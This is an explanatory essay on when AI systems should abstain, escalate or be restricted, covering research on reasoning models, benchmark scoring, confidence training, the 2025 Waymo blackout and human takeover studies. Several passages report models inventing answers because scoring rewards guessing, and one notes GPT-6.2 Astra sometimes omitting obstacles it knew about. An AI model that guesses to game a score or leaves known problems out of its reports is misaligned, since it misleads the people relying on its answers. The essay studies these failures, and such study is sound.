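Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had previously never finished reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, abstention rose by 28 points, but invented answers fell by only about 4. Saying "I don't know" is more useful than reasoning endlessly, and it takes less computing time. But of the two failures, only an invented answer can mislead someone, so the intervention reduced dangerous errors by less than the rise in abstention suggests.

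The instruction mattered a great deal. When the researchers ended the reasoning early without it, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30% of the unanswerable problems, nearly twice as many as with no intervention. The model still had to write something after its reasoning was cut off, and it had no guidance on what to write.

Half the problems in this test were unanswerable, which is unlikely in ordinary use. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the intervention added 53 abstentions per hundred unanswerable problems and lost 2.5 right answers per hundred answerable ones. That loss is seven problems out of 284, so it could partly be chance. If gaining an abstention matters as much as losing a right answer, the intervention helps overall only when more than about 4.5% of problems are unanswerable. A developer who expects fewer unanswerable problems could raise the probe's threshold.

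The models were also small, and all the questions were mathematics problems. On an easier set of word problems, Qwen3-14B abstained correctly 82% of the time without help, which left less room for improvement. Without a prompt that invites abstention, the models might abstain less often than these figures suggest. A hospital or company that can use a model only through a chat window cannot run a probe on the model's internal activity.

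### Why guessing pays

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning models answer too readily because their training rewards definite answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make a similar but broader argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They blame hallucinations on benchmarks that score "I don't know" no better than an error.

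Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both know the answers to 60 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One leaves those 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 4 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves blanks | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
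| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

When errors carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score, however small its chance of being right. Developers who select models by accuracy will therefore choose one that guesses over one that knows just as much and makes no errors.

Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

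The same scoring can discourage developers from adding a safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The article gives each model's accuracy and its score when an error loses one point. Subtracting that score from the accuracy gives the error rate.

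| Model | Right answers | Right answers with the check | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented about 2 to 4 errors for every correct answer lost, but it would still have lowered all four models' positions on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy.

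This account explains why developers might produce models that guess, but it doesn't show that changing the scoring rule would be enough to stop the guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a penalty gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The model also has to apply the rule to that estimate, and researchers have since tested whether models do this.

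### Telling a model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues also tested their proposal to state the scoring rule in the question. All four models abstained more often as the stated credit for abstaining rose, and this improved their scores. When an error lost one point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models adjusted in the right direction, but they remained far too confident and did not abstain nearly enough. When each error lost them three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank.

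Smaller models may not adjust to an abstention rule at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

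This apparent improvement in caution had little to do with the threshold. A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. The extra line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. The 91% alone could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the models were weighing the risk of an error.

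Moon also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The threshold still barely affected the 12 small models' decisions. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did apply the threshold when given the probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 points.

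A developer can have a separate program apply the rule instead of relying on the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded a set threshold. The system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, it clearly scored higher than the "I abstain" line.

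This method needs suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon based the conversion on questions from one set, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the system was overconfident. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than if it had answered nothing. The program still followed its rule exactly, but distribution shift had made the probabilities wrong.

### Training a model to follow a target

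Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to decide for itself whether to answer, based on the stated threshold. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, which it had seen in training. At a threshold of 30%, which was new to it, it answered only 17%, although a model that followed the rule would have answered more. An instruction unrelated to the threshold also changed how often it answered. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

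Other researchers had also failed to make one model follow different targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to a step in GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and encourages the answers with above-average rewards. To compare the answers, it subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.

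Suppose half the answers to a question are right and half are wrong, and a right answer earns 1 point.

| Target accuracy | Reward for an error | Average reward | Standard deviation | Signal after division (right, wrong) | Signal without division (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4 | 5 | +1, −1 | +5, −5 |

The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. The same happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as errors and abstentions. If all the outcomes are the same, there is no signal. Only groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions keep some information about the size of the penalty, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare. This may also explain why the coverage of TruthRL, which uses GRPO, barely changed when Zhang and colleagues varied the reward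 for abstaining.

He and colleagues left out the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with very high targets can dominate training. They therefore scaled down all the rewards for high targets, gradually increasing the effect during training. This doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, because the rewards for right answers and errors are scaled by the same factor.

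The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the target. Raising the target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the remaining questions from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. On a single 100-question test with these averages, the model would have avoided about 16 errors and given up about 14 right answers. That is a good exchange when an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good. The weights were the same at both targets, so most of the improvement must have come from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, rather than from knowing more.

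The model still missed the 90% target by 9 points, so a user who took the target as a guarantee would get nearly two errors in ten answers instead of one. But the experiment shows that training can make a small model more sensitive to the stated stakes. This improves the model's decisions even if it never learns the missing answers.

### Whether newer models have the same weakness

The claim that size and reasoning bring no benefit was too general even for models released soon after those in *AbstentionBench*, which date from early 2025 or before. Liu and colleagues found that larger models tended to abstain more. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, abstained on 37% of the unanswerable competition problems, compared with 21% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Four leading models of late 2025 also abstained more when Kalai and colleagues raised the stakes.

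By spring 2026, models with similar general ability differed widely in how often they abstained. The website Live in the Future collected results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on the questions it didn't get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, although the three models scored within about three points of each other on a general index of ability. These differences suggest that abstention depends heavily on developers' training choices and doesn't simply improve with general ability.

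None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the 24% figure does not fairly describe them. But the more general problem persisted, since GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes failed to report obstacles it knew about. Users may find such an omission harder to notice than a wrong answer to a factual question.

### Failures that more reasoning does not repair

A model can also fail because it never recognizes the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

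The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to succeed consistently across a group, the average for these five fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Chance could account for much of the fall, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent questions will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The fall still matters when automating a job with many easy steps, because one error can spoil the whole job.

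These error rates are higher than one would expect on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions whose original version had made at least one of five earlier models fail at least once in four attempts.

Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. This may be because reasoning can correct a bad inference but can't fix what the model misperceived. If a model mistakes a steaming mug for one without steam, it can recount the mugs and get the same wrong total. It may have no reason to doubt its answer, in which case training it to act on its doubts wouldn't help.

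Repeating the question can reveal some of these errors. Each of the five best models got at least one question right in every group of four, so they had some ability at each task but didn't use it reliably. If a model gives different answers to the same question, a system like the one Kalai and colleagues tested can abstain.

Other visual failures are more persistent. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception with 2,876 items, found 461 that none of eight models solved in any of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, added to the benchmark later, did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on some abilities, including colour perception. Counting was the weakest ability, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%, and it remained poor even in models with better overall scores. Waiting for the model to express doubt is of little use for a task like this, so a developer could instead exclude requests to count things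 in pictures or send them to a person.

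## What happens when the fallback is overloaded or inattentive?

Declining a hard case, or sending it to a person, protects people only if what happens next is safe. If a model won't count the mugs in a photograph, someone can count them later, but when a self-driving car stops in traffic to ask for help, the car and the people behind it can't wait that long. Escalation works only if help comes promptly and the helper decides well. The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 tested the first condition, and experiments on drivers and doctors have tested the second.

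### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply.

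*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. The first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called about that car at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

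The hotline, a second fallback for cars that the first had failed to get moving, was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

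Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. A company can stop taking new passengers at once, but the cars already on the road still have to go somewhere. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company didn't immediately cancel trips in progress because it aims to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

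The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In one of the 42, a Waymo car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true number was higher because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the March hearing, but some cars stopped more than once. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

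### Why twelve assistants can be plenty one day and far too few the next

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, which together average 500 requests an hour. Each request takes a minute to answer, so 12 assistants can answer 720 an hour. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly total is about √500, or 22, so nearly every hour will bring between 430 and 570 requests, and practically none will bring more than 720.

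Then the power fails, and the cars start making 10,000 requests an hour, 20 times the usual rate. The assistants can still answer only 720, so the backlog grows by 9,280 an hour. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at the same time, but the company had thought twelve assistants were plenty because it assumed that difficult cases arrive independently. The average rate of requests, which stays constant for a system that can't learn, is therefore a poor guide to how many staff it needs.

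The backlog can't keep growing at this pace, because a waiting car makes no new requests. But that only means that the company runs out of moving cars. Each moving car now asks for help ten times an hour. If *M* cars are moving, they make 10*M* requests an hour, and the number settles when cars stop as fast as the assistants release them:

10*M* = 720, so *M* = 72.

The other 928 cars are standing still. About 850 of them will have stopped within the first 15 minutes. From then on, a typical car drives for six minutes and waits for 77.

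| Situation | Requests an hour by each moving car | Requests the staff can answer in an hour | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 720 | About 8 |
| Blackout | 10 | 720 | 928 |
| Blackout, twice as many staff | 10 | 1,440 | 856 |
| Blackout, requests cut by 90% | 1 | 720 | 280 |
| Blackout, requests cut by 95% | 0.5 | 720 | About 8 |

Doubling the staff hardly helps, while reducing the number of requests helps a great deal only if the staff can answer all those that remain.

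The example is harsher than Waymo's situation because it assumes that every car waits for an answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who investigated remote assistance in 2026, Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant replies. But the example is also too mild, because it ignores cars that block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were doing this during the blackout, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. If ten cars are lined up on a narrow street, answering the other nine achieves nothing until the first one moves. Smith adds that a poor method of sorting requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

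Growth can make a company more vulnerable to such an event. With 10,000 cars and 5,000 independent requests an hour, the standard deviation is about 71 requests. The company could safely plan for 5,300 requests on ordinary days, a margin of 6% instead of 44%. That smaller margin would leave it less prepared for times when requests were not independent.

Waymo says in its letter that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for more than 3,000 cars. The company expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves, and plans to adjust its staffing to match. Better software would then leave fewer people available in an emergency, unless Waymo kept some in reserve. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government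 to make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures.

### Asking for help less often

Waymo chose to reduce the requests with the blackout marking described earlier. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, told the March hearing that during a regional outage, cars that come to a dark signal now "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo could therefore repair the fault at least partly without teaching its cars a new skill, since they could already handle most dark signals alone.

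An unnecessary request does little harm while assistants are idle, but in a blackout it delays a car that needs help. A car should also be less ready to ask when the wait is long. If a wrong crossing counts as a loss of 20 and a brief wait as a loss of 1, Chow's rule gives the same 95% confidence threshold for crossing without asking as before. But if asking means blocking the intersection for an hour, a loss of 8, the threshold falls to 1 − 8/20, or 60%.

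A car with a lower threshold for crossing without confirmation will also cross wrongly more often. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, cites a news report in which observers described some cars running through dark intersections during the blackout. These accounts are secondhand, but they describe the mistake that confirmation requests were meant to prevent. Waymo therefore needs to track wrong crossings as well as delays when it reduces its cars' confirmation requests.

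An update for dark signals also does not help with other events that affect many cars at once. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that on July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of the company's cars ran out of charge that holiday. More remote advice could not have moved the cars that had no charge. Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them at major events.

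Waymo can sometimes avoid an overload by withdrawing its cars. On November 18, 2026, it paused service in San Francisco after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused all service in the city at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*). Like the freeway restrictions, this keeps the cars away from conditions they handle badly. But it requires advance notice, which Waymo can get for a storm but not for a substation fire or an earthquake.

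For emergencies that come without warning, SFMTA wants regulators to require each company to write an emergency plan, consult the city about it and test it in joint exercises. Through these exercises, the city could find out before a real emergency whether someone answers the hotline. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet.

### The numbers Waymo has not released

On January 9, 2026, a Waymo representative refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the information a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Three weeks later the company released the count of stops. At the March hearing it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had per remote assistant, or when it would be able to respond faster. By then the letter to Markey had given rough worldwide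 figures for staff and cars, but these don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco on the evening of the blackout.

The taxi workers' filing notes that Waymo also left out the number of confirmation requests, the response times and the number of cars that stalled while waiting for an answer. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers how often their cars get remote help, and all seven refused to say.

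Waymo argues that the raw number of requests doesn't matter in judging its cars, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to using the number to measure driving skill. But to judge whether the fallback can cope, a city needs to know how many requests are still waiting for a person and how fast people answer them. In the example above, an update that halved the requests would leave 856 cars standing still, while one that cut them by 95% would leave about eight. Without these figures, San Francisco can't tell which update Waymo's resembles.

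### Where a stopped car is safe

A car that gets no response is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier. The concept comes from J3016, a standard that sorts automated driving into levels. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over on request, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum safety requirement for this stopped state. Smith would call a car level 4 if it keeps driving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while waiting for remote assistance. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3. By this test, the cars that waited at dark intersections depended on human help more than the word "driverless" suggests.

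Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its letter that a car that can't keep a stable connection should similarly look for a safe place to pull over. By Waymo's account, the assistants were reachable but slow during the blackout, and the cars waited for them. With a time limit, a car could treat a long delay like a lost connection. It would still need somewhere to pull over, which may be hard to find on a crowded street when hundreds of other cars are looking too.

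Pulling over can also be the wrong response. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and engineers on the investigation found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which it was designed to respond to by moving out of traffic. Regulators took away Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal.

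The car dragged the pedestrian while its software was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Staying in the live lane would have been much safer. Smith's test allows for this, because a careful human driver who had just hit someone would stay put. But the crash shows that no single maneuver is safe every time a car is in trouble. To choose between stopping and pulling over, the software has to identify at least part of what has gone wrong, and its failure to do that may be the reason the car is in trouble.

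### The person who takes over

People who answer requests for help also make mistakes. According to Markey's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All the companies Markey questioned had said that their cars would ignore unsafe advice. A car can reject advice that would send it into a cyclist it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer about something it was already unsure about.

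*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes many of the difficulties that operators of industrial plants and aircraft face when they take over from a machine. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever they cannot automate, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so. They also lose track of what the process is doing, so when an alarm sounds they have to make decisions before they understand the situation. They cannot solve this by watching more closely, because even motivated people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

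These problems get worse as the automation improves. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year in a car that needs a person to take over once every 100 miles gets 100 chances a year to practice. If the car improves so that this happens only once every 10,000 miles, the driver gets one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If that isn't possible, she suggested practice on a simulator, though this can't prepare them for a fault that nobody has foreseen.

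Waymo's remote assistants, by contrast, don't watch any particular car, so they have no long, dull periods in which their attention can wander, and they get plenty of practice with routine requests. But each request brings them into a scene they know nothing about, usually for a few seconds. They are most likely to have trouble with rare kinds of request, and during a surge they have to handle many of those quickly.

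In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control of an automated car at 70 mph. When prompted to take over in the absence of an emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, long enough for the car to travel between about 200 feet and half a mile. Drivers who had been busy with another task were slower and varied more. A car that allows 10 seconds for a handover may therefore give a typical driver enough time but not a slow one.

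*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), which combines the results of 129 experiments, found that drivers took over faster in more urgent situations. It also offers some of the best evidence that practice and design help. Drivers took over sooner if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and if the car alerted them with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They took longer if they had been using a handheld device. But these findings concern speed, and a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer the wrong way. Practice may also help much less after a year than after a few minutes, and the owner of a reliable car would go closer to a year between takeovers.

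### Deciding after a model abstains

A doctor who receives a case from an AI system usually has more time than a driver, but the handover can still affect the doctor's decision. Most estimates of how well a person and a system will do together assume that the person decides as if the system didn't exist. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

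Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled the first three cases without the model. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's prediction for every condition. The remaining 134 saw only some of the predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

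The researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. This failure detector was better than any hospital could have, so the experiment isolates how the handover affects the person.

Clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time for conditions where the researchers judged the model's predictions potentially harmful. This fell to 50% when they saw the predictions, and hiding them recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who read that the model had deferred were significantly more likely than those working alone to leave a patient's condition untreated. Jabbour and colleagues note that for acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment.

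One possible explanation is that the model still gave predictions for the patient's other conditions. A clinician who sees that pneumonia is likely, and that the model has deferred on heart failure, may treat the pneumonia without checking for heart failure. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral did not mean the patient was healthy, so telling them once was apparently not enough to prevent the problem. The increase was greatest among those who had never used AI in their practice, so experience may help, although clinicians who choose to use AI could differ in other ways. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also account for some of the change.

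The wording of a handover matters too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of them, and the researchers chose the set so that its guess was right on half. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both.

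People judged significantly more accurately when they learned that the model had deferred but did not see its guess. The notice may have prompted them to look harder, whereas a guess that is right half the time can only distract them. This is good evidence that a small change to the interface can help, and it required no extra training. But Jabbour and colleagues also showed a notice of deferral and hid the prediction, and their clinicians still missed more conditions than they did alone. A notice that works for a single yes-or-no question may not work when a doctor has several related decisions to make.

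These results matter for the deferral rule because developers often estimate experts' accuracy from experts working alone. Suppose the system would be right on 60% of its hard cases and a doctor working alone on 70%, with the same losses as before, 20 for an error and 1 for asking. The average loss is then 8 if the system keeps the cases and 7 if it hands them over. If doctors are right on only 62% of the cases the system passes to them, the loss from handing over rises to 8.6, and the system should keep the cases or the hospital should change how it presents them.

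## Which response costs least, and compared with what?

The best response for a given system depends on what each option costs. Suppose a system faces 10,000 cases and would get 500 of them wrong. Its detector flags 450 of these hard cases (90%) and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 190 of the other 9,500 (2%), for a total of 640 flags. Each failure that gets through costs 100 units, which count injuries and wasted time as well as money. Handing a case to a person costs 5, and we assume for now that the person always gets it right. Instead of using the detector, the developer could draw a boundary that excludes 400 hard cases and 950 easy ones, at a cost of 1 per excluded case.

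| Response | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 500 × 100 | 50,000 |
| Escalate flagged cases | 640 × 5 + 50 × 100 | 8,200 |
| Abstain, if a refusal costs 1 | 640 × 1 + 50 × 100 | 5,640 |
| Abstain, if a refusal costs 50 | 640 × 50 + 50 × 100 | 37,000 |
| Restrict, with no detector | 1,350 × 1 + 100 × 100 | 11,350 |
| Withhold | 10,000 × *a* | 10,000*a* |

In the last row, *a* is the average cost per case of whatever people use now.

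A refusal might cost 1 when a chatbot declines a question and 50 when a car stops in traffic. Leaving withholding aside, abstaining costs least for the chatbot, but for the car it costs more than three times as much as restriction. Abstaining costs less than handing over when a refusal costs less than 5. Restriction costs less than abstaining when a refusal costs more than about 10. Above about 70, the car would do better to ignore its detector and drive on.

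Of the 8,200 that escalation costs, 5,000 comes from the 50 missed failures. Halving the number of misses would save 2,375 after paying for 25 more handovers, compared with 1,600 from halving the price of a handover.

### When the ranking changes

The next table varies the share of hard cases that the detector catches and keeps the false alarms at 190.

| Hard cases caught | Escalate | Abstain (refusal costs 1) | Abstain (refusal costs 50) | Restrict |
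|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27,200 | 25,440 | 47,000 | 11,350 |
| 80% | 12,950 | 10,590 | 39,500 | 11,350 |
| 90% | 8,200 | 5,640 | 37,000 | 11,350 |
| 99% | 3,925 | 1,185 | 34,750 | 11,350 |

If the detector catches a share *d* of the hard cases, escalation costs

5(500*d* + 190) + 100 × 500(1 − *d*) = 50,950 − 47,500*d*.

This equals the cost of restriction when *d* is about 83%. For the chatbot's refusals, the crossover is at about 78%.

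A developer could cross one of these points without noticing. If new conditions lower detection from 90% to 80%, undetected failures double from 50 to 100, and restriction then costs less than escalation. But flagged cases fall only from 640 to 590, so someone watching the handover rate would see a slight drop that looks like an improvement.

Mistakes by the person who takes over can also change the ranking. If that person gets a tenth of the 450 hard cases wrong, escalation costs another 4,500, for a total of 12,700. That is more than restriction costs, even with 90% detection. Restriction depends just as much on a good boundary. If the boundary excluded only 300 of the hard cases, restriction would cost 21,250.

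Developers can also combine responses. After the boundary removes 1,350 cases, 100 hard and 8,550 easy ones remain. If the detector works as well on these as before, it catches 90 of the hard cases and wrongly flags 171 easy ones. Handing over all 261 brings the total cost to 3,655, less than half that of escalation alone. This consists of 1,350 for the cases removed, 1,305 for the handovers and 1,000 for the 10 hard cases missed. The saving is much smaller if all 50 of the detector's original misses are among the remaining cases, which raises the total to 7,455.

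Adding the detector to the boundary raises the car's total from 11,350 to 15,400 if the car stops in traffic at every flag. Only about a third of the flags are now right, because the boundary has already removed most of the hard cases. Under Chow's rule, a stop that is half as bad as a failure is worthwhile only when failure is at least 50% likely. A detector whose flags were worth acting on may therefore stop being useful once the boundary is in place.

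### Perfection or the existing alternative

Whether withholding is the best response depends on *a*. If the people who now handle these cases get one in a hundred wrong, at a cost of 100 per error, then *a* is 1 and withholding costs 10,000, which is more than escalation but less than restriction. If they get only one in two hundred wrong, withholding costs 5,000, less than any response in the first table.

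The cost of excluding a case should usually rise and fall with *a*, since the same people would handle it. The restricted system still handles 8,650 cases and fails on 100, an average cost of about 1.16 per case. Restriction therefore beats withholding only if people do worse than that. (This assumes that the excluded cases are about as hard for people as the rest.)

Someone who judges the system against perfection in effect sets *a* to zero. Withholding the system then looks harmless, and every version of it looks too dangerous, no matter how many mistakes people make without it.

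Judging the system only against what it replaces can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose that *a* is 6, perhaps because many people currently get no help. A system that acts on everything costs 5 per case, so its developer can truthfully claim that it beats the existing alternative. But the same system would cost 0.82 per case with a detector and people to take the hard cases, so the developer would be causing 41,800 in avoidable harm. A fair comparison therefore includes the other ways of using the same system.

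### Waymo's crash record

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Waymo itself. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, with about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

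The benchmark starts with police-recorded crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits it to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes, which federal researchers estimate are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this allowance, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, a figure that includes no such allowance.

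The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human drivers in each city.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's cars crashed somewhat more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their advantage over human drivers looks larger in San Francisco because human drivers crash more than three times as often there.

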